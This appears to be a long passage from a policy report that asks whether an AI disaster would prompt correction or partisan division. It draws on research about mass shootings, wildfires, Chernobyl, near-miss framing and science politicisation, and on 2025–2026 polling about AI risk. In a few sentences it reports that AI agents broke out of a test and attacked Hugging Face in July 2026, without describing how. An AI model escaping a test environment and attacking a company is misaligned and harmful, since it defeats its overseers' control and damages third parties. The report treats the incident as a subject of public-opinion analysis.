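In *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (2020), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin studied more than 20,000 gun bills that state legislators introduced between 1989 and 2014. They compared changes in states after a mass shooting with changes in other states over the same period. A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills in the state by about 15 percent over the following year, and by more when the shooting received more news coverage. Each death in a mass shooting influenced legislators far more than a death in an ordinary gun homicide, although ordinary homicides kill many more people.

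Most bills never become law, and the effect of mass shootings on the laws that passed depended on which party controlled the legislature. Under Republican control, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Luca and his colleagues found no significant effect on new laws when Democrats were in control.

The result for Democratic legislatures does not rule out an effect there. States pass few gun laws each year, which makes a moderate effect hard to detect, and states with strict laws have less left to tighten. The data also stop in 2014. Poliquin later told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected campaigners for stricter laws to be better informed after future shootings and to have specific policies ready. According to the same article, The Trace, a news organisation that covers gun violence, counted more than 400 cities and towns in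 20 states that had passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions. Local officials can therefore weaken a partisan law long before a new majority can repeal it.

Voters near the shootings moved in a different direction from Republican legislators. Yousaf (2021) found in *Sticking to One's Guns* that a mass shooting reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the county where it took place. He argues that shootings are largely random once population is taken into account. He got similar results when he compared successful attacks with failed ones, which helps rule out the possibility that these counties were already turning against the party.

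A loss of that size puts little pressure on a state legislature. If the county holds 5 percent of the state's voters, a shift of 1.7 points there moves the statewide vote by less than a tenth of a point. Legislators from other districts can lose more by offending their own supporters, who may have drawn a different conclusion from the news.

Comparisons between nearby and distant places also miss any change that the two share, which is a serious limitation for studying AI disasters. If a shooting turned voters against Republicans by 5.7 points in the county where it happened and by 4 points everywhere else, the comparison would show an effect of only 1.7 points. If an AI failure emptied bank accounts in every state on the same morning, there would be no unaffected county to use for comparison, and researchers might find no local effect even though the whole country had changed its mind.

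### Wildfires and ballot measures

Californians vote directly on some laws, so researchers can test whether a disaster persuades people to accept the cost of a remedy. In *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas*, Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) used the timing of wildfires to estimate how a recent fire nearby changed support for costly climate-related ballot measures. Support rose by 5 to 6 percentage points among people living within 5 kilometres of a fire. The effect shrank with distance and was close to zero beyond 15 kilometres.

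Nearly all of the rise came from areas that vote Democratic, and a fire made almost no difference in strongly Republican areas. Hazlett and Mildenberger conclude that living through a climate-related threat can make people more willing to act, but mainly where voters already believe in climate change. A voter will count a fire as a reason to vote for a climate measure only if they believe that climate change makes fires worse and that the measure would help.

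The data describe areas rather than individual voters, which leaves some doubt about whose support changed. Suppose fires raised support by 8 points among Democrats and not at all among Republicans. Support would then rise by 5.6 points in an area that was 70 percent Democratic and by 2.4 points in one that was 30 percent Democratic. The observed rise in Republican areas was almost zero, so either Democrats there reacted less than Democrats elsewhere, or some Republicans became less supportive and offset the Democrats' increase. Voters' reactions may depend on their neighbours' beliefs as well as their own.

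A survey of 1,042 people about their memories of wildfires and their views on policy had more hopeful results. Stanford News reports that the survey, by a team led by Iris Hui, suggested that personal experience of fire may narrow the gap between the parties over climate policy. Both findings can be right, since telling an interviewer that the government should do more costs nothing, while the ballot measures would have cost voters money. People may also agree on protecting towns from fire but still disagree about emissions. For AI, this is a reason to expect more agreement on repairing whatever failed, such as a grid's manual controls, than on limiting the development of more capable systems.

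The sharp decline with distance counts against the correction view. Even in Democratic areas, people 20 kilometres from a fire seem to have voted much as they would have anyway, though they must have known about it. If voters need to be closer than that to a danger before they will vote to reduce it, an AI disaster in one city may do little to persuade the rest of the country. However, the first large AI disaster would give everyone new information, whereas Californians had already seen many fires and had little to learn from a distant one.

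### How one event produces opposite laws

Both parties can be sincerely horrified by a shooting and still respond in opposite ways, because they disagree about the cause. Many Democrats think the killer got a gun too easily, while many Republicans think the problem was that the victims had no gun to defend themselves with. The shooting makes guns a more urgent subject for both parties, so legislators write more gun laws, and the majority party decides what those laws contain.

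This can happen without anybody changing their opinion about guns. Suppose two state legislatures, one Democratic and one Republican, each pass four gun laws in an ordinary year and eight in the year after a shooting. Three quarters of the Democratic legislature's laws tighten the rules, and three quarters of the Republican legislature's laws loosen them. After the shooting, the Democratic state's yearly balance rises from two laws in favour of tightening to four, and the Republican state's rises from two in favour of loosening to four. The legal difference between the two states doubles, while the national average stays the same.

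The real results were less symmetrical than this. Luca and his colleagues found a clear effect only in Republican legislatures. A party that fears new restrictions may hurry to prevent them or want to reassure its supporters. Organised groups allied with it may also have had more bills ready.

Wildfires moved voters in Democratic areas but not in Republican ones. If 60 percent of voters in a Democratic area and 40 percent in a Republican area supported a measure before a fire, a 5-point rise in the Democratic area alone would widen the gap from 20 points to 25, but it would also raise overall support and make the measure more likely to pass. A wider partisan gap after a disaster therefore does not by itself show that correction has become less likely. That depends on whether the unpersuaded side can block the remedy. It may not be able to in a ballot that needs a simple majority, but it may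 well be able to in a Senate where a minority can stop most bills.

An AI disaster could easily lead to disagreements like these, or like those over Covid-19. If criminals used an AI model to shut down hospitals, one party might demand limits on such models, and the other might demand faster work on AI defences and fewer rules for the companies building them.

Guns and climate were already partisan issues in the United States when these shootings and fires happened. The two studies therefore support only part of the politicisation view. They show that disasters can fail to unite people once parties have taken sides, but not that parties will take sides on AI, or what would happen if the disaster came first. Voters with no settled explanation of AI failures might accept a new one from investigators. They might also rely unusually heavily on party leaders. Researchers can test this second possibility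 by creating party divisions in experiments.

### Chernobyl and the reactors that nobody built

The response to the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 can be used to test a different worry, that a frightened society will correct too much. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a draft labelled preliminary, covers all 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear power plant. In 1985, 294 of the world's 363 working reactors were in 15 democracies. Before the accident, the average democracy in the group added about one reactor a year. Afterwards it added fewer than one every two years, and eventually none.

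The table gives their estimates of how much the yearly growth in working reactors fell in each country after Chernobyl.

| What the estimate allows for | All 34 countries | 15 democracies | 19 other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent differences between countries | −0.30 | −0.70 | 0.01 (no clear change) |
| The same, and national income per person | −0.68 | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| The same as the first row, and each country's own trend | −0.61 | −1.01 | −0.30 |

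Growth fell much further in democracies in every version of the analysis. The non-democracies, classified as of 1985, include China and South Korea, which kept building. In an earlier version of the work, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, Qian (2023) attributed the decline to longer construction delays in democracies and found a sharper slowdown in those with large fossil fuel reserves.

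These figures compare the years before and after Chernobyl, and the accident happened at the same time for every country, so anything else that changed in the mid-1980s could account for part of the drop. Oil prices collapsed in early 1986, which made the alternatives to nuclear power cheaper. American electricity companies had not ordered a new reactor since 1978, so much of the American shortfall predates Chernobyl. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* likewise treats the accident as only one of the industry's problems. According to *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016), only a handful of statistical studies had examined how nuclear accidents affect policy and construction. In one of them, Matthew Fuhrmann found that economic development significantly influenced reactor building.

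Better evidence that the accident itself changed people's politics comes from Sweden, where the fallout landed unevenly. In *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout*, Mehic (2020) compared measurements of radioactive caesium in the ground with election results for the Green Party, which opposed nuclear power and entered parliament in 1988. After adjusting for local opinion of nuclear power before the accident, he found that voters in places with more fallout were more likely to choose the Greens. In this case a party brought the response to a disaster into parliament, which is how politicisation can help a society correct course.

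Makarin and his colleagues thought public fear was only part of the explanation and suspected that fossil fuel interests had made use of it. They tracked US campaign donations and congressional votes from 1979 to 2014. Before Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more fossil fuel money were no less likely to vote for nuclear power. Afterward, the same members voted against nuclear power more often when they had received more of this money, mainly on bills with close votes. Relative to donations from other companies, those from fossil fuel companies rose by about 40 percent in the 1986 election cycle and were about 49 percent higher over the next decade.

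The estimates for donations are imprecise, and nobody knows what the donors wanted in return. Oil companies faced a price collapse in 1986 and had many reasons to give money to politicians. The newspaper evidence is also ambiguous. Papers that had carried more fossil fuel advertising before the accident published more anti-nuclear articles after it, but the companies did not buy more advertising. Editors may have been protecting their advertising income, or papers in coal and oil regions may have had readers who disliked nuclear power.

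British records allow a cleaner test, because miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament. After Chernobyl, these members gave about one more anti-nuclear speech every eight months than their colleagues. Nearly all of the extra speeches mentioned coal, and roughly three in five mentioned Chernobyl. A general concern for safety is an unlikely explanation, because members sponsored by other unions showed no such change and the miner-sponsored members did not start talking more about health or clean water. But mines were closing quickly, with employment in the industry falling from 237,000 in 1980 to 49,000 in 1990, and its representatives would have fought nuclear power to some extent without an accident. The increase also began in 1987, as an election approached, and not in the weeks when people were most afraid.

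Chernobyl led to some well-aimed corrections. Engineers studied and upgraded the other reactors of the same design, and governments promised to tell one another about accidents that could affect other countries. But the slowdown in construction may have made the remaining industry less safe. Democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and Makarin and his colleagues found that older reactors and earlier designs have more accidents.

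They also estimated how the missing plants affected health. In satellite data from 2001 to 2020, the air over the nearest city becomes cleaner after a nuclear plant opens. They calculated that one plant saves about 816,000 years of life and multiplied this by the 389 plants that Chernobyl had prevented, which gives about 318 million years of life lost worldwide, including 141 million in the United States.

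They warn readers not to take the total literally. It could also be too high because the figure of 389 counts reactors, whereas the health benefit is for a whole plant, and many plants have two or more reactors. If plants averaged two reactors, the total would fall by half, to about 159 million. The calculation also assumes that Chernobyl alone, not cost, prevented about ten reactors a year for 38 years. The total could also be too low, since the 389 is based on the smallest of the three estimates for all countries, and either of the others would at least double it.

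Makarin and his colleagues could not estimate the harm from accidents at the unbuilt reactors, but a rough calculation suggests how much harm it would take to offset the estimated health loss. If 389 reactors had come into use at a steady pace over 38 years, they would have run for about 7,400 reactor-years. The draft gives a yearly chance of core damage of 1 in 20,000 for the older American designs. At that rate, the expected number of such accidents at the extra reactors is about 0.37. To cancel even a tenth of the health loss, each accident would have to destroy about 86 million years of life, far more than mainstream estimates of Chernobyl's toll. Whether the world over-corrected therefore depends more on how many of the 389 reactors anyone would have built than on how dangerous reactors are.

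An over-correction on AI would be just as hard to see. If a badly written rule delayed a cure by ten years, few people would blame the rule for the patients who died waiting. The lobbying might be different, though. Coal and oil companies had plenty of money and stood to gain if nuclear power failed. AI has no single rival industry like that, and much of the organised money belongs to the developers, who can use it to resist new limits or to steer them towards competitors. The miners' unions may be the closer parallel, because people whose jobs AI threatens would have strong reason to make the safety argument after a disaster. They could supply the votes for a strict law whether or not it dealt with the cause.

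Nuclear power was also unusually easy for a frightened public to stop. A reactor needs a site, a series of permits and investors willing to wait years, and opponents can stop it by delaying any of these. An AI model is harder to stop because a company can copy it in minutes once it is trained. The data centres that run models are easier to block than the models themselves, because they need land, electricity and local permission. A frightened public might therefore block new data centres while leaving the most dangerous models in use.

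## Experiments on near misses and party cues

Researchers can give randomly chosen groups different accounts of the same danger and compare their answers, since they cannot stage a real AI disaster. Random assignment should make the groups similar in age, party and everything else, so a large difference in their answers almost certainly comes from the accounts. Studies of real disasters rarely allow such a clean comparison. The drawback is that people respond to a few paragraphs, usually within minutes, and their answers have no consequences for them.

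### Luck or resilience

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) asked why people are so often unprepared for hazards they know about. They suspected that this was partly due to earlier near misses, which they defined as events in which luck prevented a disaster. Their experiments dealt with households deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling.

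Tinsley and colleagues found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took more risks, such as skipping precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held among people with very different levels of expertise. They treat the careless reaction as the default, which the other interpretation has to overcome. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a companion study from 2011 in which both risk experts and ordinary people became less protective after a near miss.

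On PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, near-miss researchers describe two ways to interpret a near miss, which they call "resilient" and "vulnerable". In one of their examples, a house escapes a mudslide because of where some trees happen to stand. The owner can conclude that the house is in a safe place (the resilient reading) or that it would have been destroyed if the trees had grown a few metres to the left (the vulnerable reading). Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations seem to learn from obvious failures but find it harder to learn from events in which chance helped avert a failure.

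The two readings can produce very different estimates of risk. Suppose a hospital's AI system orders a fatal overdose three times in five years, and each time a nurse happens to notice. An administrator who counts only deaths sees five safe years. Another, who thinks nurses would miss one such order in five, expects a death about every eight years (0.6 orders a year times 0.2).

The resilient reading is sometimes correct. If the hospital's software had blocked all three orders automatically and would do so again, the same record would be fairly good evidence that the safeguards work. Tinsley and her colleagues could call the careless reaction a mistake because their definition of a near miss included luck. After a real AI incident, people may disagree about whether luck or safeguards limited the harm, and the developer, who knows most about what happened, has an interest in crediting the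 safeguards. For example, one person can say that the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 did limited harm, and another that the harm was limited only because of the target the agents chose.

These results support Gwern's objection that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from an event, but they also suggest that the way someone describes the event can change that conclusion. An investigator may do more for safety by reporting how close a system came to killing people, and what stopped it, than by reporting only that nobody died.

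People may also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire for measuring this tendency, initially developed with 21 questions and 298 respondents. If the tendency is stable, people will disagree about an AI near miss even if no politician mentions it. The disagreement would become partisan only if one interpretation were more common in one party, or if party leaders pushed their supporters towards different interpretations.

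### How a new risk divides people

Most dangers never divide the public along group lines. Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017), in *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, point out that Americans do not argue about medical X-rays or the magnetic fields around power lines, though it is easy to imagine that they might. They think a risk becomes divisive when people start discussing it in phrases that express contempt for a rival group, because people's positions on the risk then become a sign of loyalty to their own group.

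Their main example compares the vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV), two sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer. Public health agencies added the hepatitis B vaccine to nearly every state's list of required childhood vaccines, most parents first heard of it from a doctor, and well over 90 percent of children received it. The HPV vaccine's manufacturer wanted to establish itself before a competitor arrived, so it campaigned for state legislatures to make the vaccine compulsory for schoolgirls. Parents heard about it from political news, and the proposals failed in dozens of states in 2007 and 2008. The comparison is imperfect because hepatitis B also spreads through blood and parents may have associated it less with sex. Still, it suggests that how the public learns about a risk can matter as much as the risk itself.

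Kahan and colleagues tested the idea with Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that had been linked to birth defects in Brazil, because Americans had not yet taken sides on it. In April and May 2016 they had 2,400 American adults each read one of three news stories, all with the same accurate health information. One was a plain public health story. Another opened with a campaign group's warning that global warming could spread the virus, and the third opened with a different group's warning that illegal immigrants could spread it.

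The researchers sorted people by cultural outlook. Hierarchical individualists accept differences in rank and dislike government interference, while egalitarian communitarians want less inequality and more collective action. The table shows how worried the two groups were about Zika, in standard deviations above or below the average. The immigration figures are calculated from the changes the researchers report.

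| Opening of the story | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Global warming | −0.49 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Immigration | 0.16 | −0.06 | −0.22 |

If worry follows a bell curve in each group, the average egalitarian communitarian was more worried than about 67 percent of hierarchical individualists after the plain story. The figure rose to 77 percent after the global warming story and fell to 41 percent after the immigration story. Average worry across the whole sample barely changed, so reporting only the average would have hidden nearly all of these differences.

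The global warming story made its natural audience no more worried than the plain story did, so it widened the gap between the two sides only by making hierarchical individualists less worried. The immigration story did alarm hierarchical individualists, but it made the other side less worried than the plain story had, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Framing by political advocacy groups may jeopardize public understanding of Zika*. Campaigners who link an AI accident to their side's favourite cause could similarly make opponents less worried without making supporters much more worried.

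The political stories also left people slightly worse informed. On a 16-question test about Zika, their readers scored 0.12 standard deviations lower than readers of the plain story. People with a good understanding of science were especially likely to accept false claims that suited their side. Those one standard deviation above average were 27 percentage points more likely to wrongly agree that Europe had a Zika outbreak when fear of Zika fitted their group's outlook than when it didn't, compared with about 4 points for people of average understanding.

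That is bad news for anyone who hopes educated voters will settle arguments about an AI disaster. But the split may instead arise because people who cannot assess every danger use who is speaking as a shortcut. If so, clearer information should help. Kahan and his colleagues doubt this explanation because they would expect people who reason well to need the shortcut less, though they accept that their experiment does not settle the question.

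The study provides only limited evidence about politicisation. People disagreed about how much to worry about Zika, but the stories did not change support for measures against it, such as a vaccine or more money for disease control. Nearly everyone already favoured these measures, which left little room for change. Kahan and his colleagues expect that repeated exposure to such stories would eventually divide people over policy too, but the experiment did not test this because each person was given only one.

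The other limit is that the split followed cultural outlook, and the researchers could not reproduce the result when they sorted people from left to right instead. The experiment therefore shows that a few sentences can make a new danger part of an existing cultural dispute, but it is only indirect evidence about party cues.

### Warnings and corrections

Bolsen and Druckman (2015), in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, tested whether anyone can undo the damage done by politicising science. They use "politicisation" to mean stressing the uncertainty that all science contains in order to cast doubt on what scientists broadly agree on. This is narrower than party conflict, and their experiments named no party.

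The participants were 2,484 American adults recruited online. About half gave their views on fracking, a way of extracting oil and gas by injecting fluid into rock, and the rest on carbon nanotubes, tiny graphite tubes that help turn sunlight into electricity. Some read nothing before giving their views. Others read about a scientific study in favour of the technology, and some of those also read that politics influences nearly all scientific work and that it was unclear what to believe.

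The warning came before the doubt and the correction after it, but their wording was almost the same. Both told people not to let politics influence their assessment, because a consensus of scientists considered the technology better for the environment than other ways of producing energy. One group was also told at the start that they would have to justify their opinions. The table gives the share of each group that supported the technology.

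| What people read | Fracking | Nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 22% |
| Study in favour | 95% | 94% |
| Study and doubt | 4% | 17% |
| Warning, then study and doubt | 95% | 95% |
| Study and doubt, then correction | 20% | 32% |
| The same, by people who expected to justify their views | 85% | 76% |

The warning worked best, but the percentages of supporters exaggerate the differences because people who know nothing about a technology tend to choose the middle of the scale and so do not count as supporters. Measured by average scores on the seven-point scale, which are a better guide, the warning restored 91 percent of the support that fracking had lost because of doubt and 82 percent of the support that nanotubes had lost. The correction restored about 44 percent for each. When people expected to justify their views, it restored 69 percent for fracking and 60 percent for nanotubes.

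Bolsen and Druckman attribute the difference to the order in which people hear things. People form an opinion from the first account, then judge later evidence by whether it fits. An earlier study by the same two researchers suggests that this effect lasts. People read an argument for or against genetically modified food or nanotubes, and about ten days later they rated new facts as stronger when the facts agreed with that argument. They even took neutral facts as support for it. If people respond to AI disasters in the same way, the first widely heard explanation will have a considerable advantage over an investigator's report months later.

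Expecting to justify an opinion can also weaken the influence of a party cue. In another experiment, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook asked people about parts of a 2007 energy law. Those who knew they would have to explain themselves judged the law by its content instead of following the party they thought had sponsored it. Few voters have to explain their opinions, but members of juries and citizens' panels do. Bolsen and Druckman also suggest using a mix of Democratic and Republican sources, which would be an easy precaution for any inquiry into an AI accident.

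The warning may have been less effective than it appears, because it combined advice to ignore political claims with a statement that scientists agreed, and no group received the statement without the advice. Some of the effect may have come from hearing twice that the technology was good. The claim that scientists agreed was also debatable, as the researchers told these participants afterwards. A company could use the same method to protect a false reassurance about its AI system from later criticism.

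Honest campaigners would find the method harder to use because experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, though they may agree much more about a particular accident. Before the next accident, a government could say who will investigate, what evidence they will publish and which excuses the public should expect. That would give people a reason to wait for the findings before accepting a politician's explanation.

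Some of the research on doubt supports the correction view. Bolsen and Druckman note that in their earlier work, doubt did not weaken scientific findings *against* a new technology, probably because bad news carries more weight than good. An AI company might struggle to talk the public out of a well-supported finding that its product was dangerous. But climate change is bad news too, and doubt about it has persisted for decades, perhaps because people already depend on fossil fuels and the parties have taken sides. In a follow-up on climate change by Bolsen and Druckman, included in webinar slides from the Society for Risk Analysis (SRA, 2018), information about the scientific consensus helped only under certain conditions. The large effects found for nanotubes may therefore not carry over to an issue that people already know and argue about.

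Reassurance also made people less curious. Only 7 to 9 percent of those who read just the favourable study asked for more information, compared with 56 to 73 percent of those who read the doubts. People who worry a little after an AI near miss may be easier to mislead, but they are also more willing to find out what happened.

### A test with an AI accident

An experiment to test the correction view against the politicisation view would have to combine the design of the near-miss studies with a real party cue. Every participant would read about the hypothetical winter blackout, in which an AI system misreads a fault on the power grid. In one version, several hundred people die. In another, the weather happens to be mild and nobody is hurt. In a third, an operator uses a manual override that would have worked on any day.

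Participants are then split into four groups. The first reads no political reactions. The second reads that Democratic leaders want safety rules while Republican leaders blame the closure of coal plants, and the third reads the same statements with the parties reversed. The fourth reads that leaders of both parties want the same safety rules. In the three groups that read statements, half the participants see the investigators' findings before the statements and half see them afterwards.

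The researchers should ask about a specific rule with a price, such as a compulsory safety test that adds five dollars to the monthly electricity bill. They should also invite participants to write to their legislator, and repeat the questions six months later. If the correction view is right, the deaths should raise support in both parties even when their leaders disagree. If the politicisation view is right, the rise should shrink or disappear among supporters of whichever party's leaders oppose the rules. If a gap between the parties opened even among people who had read no political reaction, the leaders' statements could not be its only cause.

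Such an experiment would have to be large. Write p for the share of people who support the rule and d for the smallest difference worth detecting. By the usual standards, a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, comparing two groups requires

people per group = 7.84 × 2 × p × (1 − p) / d²

If p is 50 percent and d is 5 points, each group needs about 1,570 people, for a total of roughly 3,100. But testing whether a party cue widens the partisan gap requires four groups, Democrats and Republicans with and without the cue. Each group adds random error, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. The experiment needs about 3,140 people per group, or 12,500 in all, to test one cue.

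With 1,600 people, researchers could reliably detect a change in the gap only if it was about 14 points or larger. A small survey that finds no partisan reaction to an AI accident may therefore have missed a fairly large one.

### From answers to laws

A well-designed experiment can show how people respond to a party cue, but not whether party leaders will give it. The experimenter assigns positions at random, while real leaders choose theirs after considering polls, donors and what their opponents have said, and the disaster may change their choice. If several hundred deaths made it too politically damaging to oppose safety rules, the version of the experiment in which the parties are most divided would describe something that seldom happens.

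Effects also look larger in experiments than they would outside because participants have to read the material. Suppose a statement lowers support for a rule by 10 points among people who read it. If only 30 percent of voters ever see the statement and half the effect fades within a few months, support across the electorate falls by 1.5 points. But an experiment that uses a single paragraph can also understate the effect, because voters may hear a party's explanation every day for a year and repeat it to one another. Because these errors work in opposite directions, simply reducing the laboratory figure can't correct it.

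Experiments on near misses probably predict real reactions better than experiments on disasters do. Most people would learn of an AI near miss by reading a few paragraphs about it, much as participants do. But reading a paragraph about a blackout that killed hundreds is very different from living through one or seeing weeks of funerals on the news.

A law also needs more than public support. Even the six-month follow-up would not show whether a legislature passed the rule or kept it.

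## Polls, Congress and elections on AI risk

American voters of both parties worry about AI, in almost equal numbers on some questions, but members of Congress increasingly divide along party lines. This division could matter more after a disaster, when voters who now share a vague worry start hearing from their parties what to think.

### What each party's supporters say

In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, polled a national sample. Most Democrats and most Republicans expected AI to threaten the future of humanity, and majorities of both wanted strict regulation. The parties were 12 points apart on regulation, but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. The adjusted result understates the partisan divide because most liberals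 are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so adjusting for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties.

Two months later, Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that the parties' supporters gave nearly identical answers to a milder question about AI in daily life. Most polls from 2026 found wider gaps. In May, Axios published the Axios Harris poll, an annual survey of the reputations of well-known companies. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) described a June poll about jobs by Reuters and the research company Ipsos. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked about regulation and data centres in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked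 about the speed of AI development, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

The table gives the percentage of each group who agreed with the statement. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Date | Poll | Statement | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | UMass Amherst | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 56 | 60 | 53 |
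| April 2025 | UMass Amherst | The government should strictly regulate AI | 58 | 66 | 54 |
| June 2025 | Pew | More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 50 | 51 | 50 |
| May 2026 | Axios Harris | My opinion of AI has become more positive in the past year | – | 35 | 44 |
| May 2026 | Axios Harris | AI will harm my career opportunities and wages | – | 40 | 32 |
| June 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos | Worried about AI taking jobs in my household | about 50 | 61 | 47 |
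| June–July 2026 | Annenberg | AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 39 | 41 | 36 |
| June–July 2026 | Annenberg | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 68 | 80 | 58 |
| September 2026 | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 64 | 76 | 54 |
| October 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos | AI could put the future of humankind at risk | 62 (registered voters) | – | – |

Pew and AP-NORC asked about different things, so their rows don't show that the partisan gap grew from 1 point to 22 in fifteen months. A Republican who dislikes chatbots in daily life may still want American companies to develop AI quickly, for fear of China.

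The gap between the parties depends heavily on the question, even within a single survey. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, the parties were 5 points apart on whether AI would harm the country and 22 points apart on whether the government had done too little about it. In the UMass poll, the gap was 7 points on the threat to humanity and 12 on strict regulation. Democrats and Republicans seem to fear AI about equally but disagree about what the government should do. They have disagreed about regulating business for decades, so such a gap could exist even if neither party had taken a position on AI.

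Expectations of AI also differ more by use and age than by party. In the same summer survey, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. Adults under 30 were 17 points more pessimistic than those over 65, while the parties differed by only 5 points. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also concluded, as they had in 2022, that AI was not a polarised issue. However, they found that the parties' supporters differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, which could matter a great deal if scientists had to explain an AI disaster.

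### The same question, asked again

Pew's question about AI in daily life is the best guide to how opinion has changed, because its wording has stayed the same since 2021. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in 2025. Republicans had been the more worried party, but their share fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in 2025.

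The partisan gap shrank from 13 points to 1, but only because the two parties were moving in opposite directions. They may settle near agreement, or they may keep moving and diverge again. If each kept moving at the same pace for two more years, Democrats would be 15 points more worried than Republicans in 2027. These shifts don't show up in the average for all adults. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share of all adults who were more concerned than excited as 52 percent in 2023, 51 in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 52 in June 2026.

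Ratings of AI companies have split more clearly by party. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the difference was 12 points. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened, Axios reports. Between those years, Donald Trump returned to the White House and technology executives attended his inauguration. The widening gaps are roughly what one would expect if people judged each company by its political allies.

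Anthropic fits this explanation less well. It angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, yet its scores among Republicans and Democrats were only 1 point apart. Perhaps few Republicans had heard of the dispute, or they sympathised with the company.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center researchers asked two policy questions twice in 2026, mostly of the same people:

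| Statement | Party | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Democrats | 77% | 80% |
| | Republicans | 53% | 58% |
| Oppose new data centres in my area | Democrats | 57% | 69% |
| | Republicans | 39% | 54% |

Both parties moved in the same direction on both questions, and the gap between them didn't widen on either. The gap on regulation went from 24 points to 22, but its margin of error is about 7 points with samples of this size, so the change could easily be chance. The rise in opposition to data centres is much too large to be chance. Concern seems to have risen without becoming more partisan, at least over four months.

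### Before and after the summer of 2026

The second round of that survey ended on 19 July, when the public had barely begun to hear about that month's attack on Hugging Face, so it can't show how people responded to the summer's incidents. Reuters/Ipsos polls allow a rough comparison. About 62 percent of registered voters thought AI could put the future of humankind at risk, both before the incidents and in October.

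Differences in who was polled and what they were asked can create a false trend. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 58 percent of adults feared for the future of humankind, GovTech reported. The poll interviewed 4,446 people, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). The October figure is 4 points higher, but the August figure includes adults who aren't registered to vote. The wording also varies between polls. In the poll covered by Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), respondents were asked whether AI could threaten civilisation.

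The steady 62 percent is modest evidence against the correction view, because the share of voters who saw a danger to humankind did not measurably grow after AI agents broke out of a test and attacked a real company. But nobody died in the incidents, and many voters may not have followed them. A question about what AI "could" do also can't detect greater concern among people who already saw a danger. The total could also have stayed the same if Democrats had become more worried and Republicans less so, as happened with the groups in the Zika experiment. Ruling that out would require figures for each party from before and after the summer.

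### Data centres, jobs and loss of control

Opposition to data centres is a poor measure of how much people fear AI. Between the spring and summer of 2026, the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose by about 12 points, while the share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42 to 39 percent, well within the margin of error. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) notes that in polling earlier in the year, worries about the environment and local resources fuelled scepticism, although more people thought a data centre would help local tax revenue than thought it would hurt.

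Concern about jobs is broader and growing. In the Pew Research Center survey of June 2026, 71 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61 to 73 percent. Democrats were 14 points more likely than Republicans to worry about jobs in their own household. Some of that difference may come from occupation, since Democrats attract more college graduates and AI threatens much office work.

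Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' and users' intentions and people cannot stop them. Many voters take this idea seriously when pollsters ask about it. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, including most Democrats and most Republicans. In a YouGov poll, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans said they were concerned about a technology ending the human race, though the question was not specifically about AI. An earlier survey by YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI in particular ending the human race had risen since March 2025.

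Few voters treat AI as a top political issue, even among those who think it is likely to cause human extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in late May and early June 2026. The poll found that 27 percent thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

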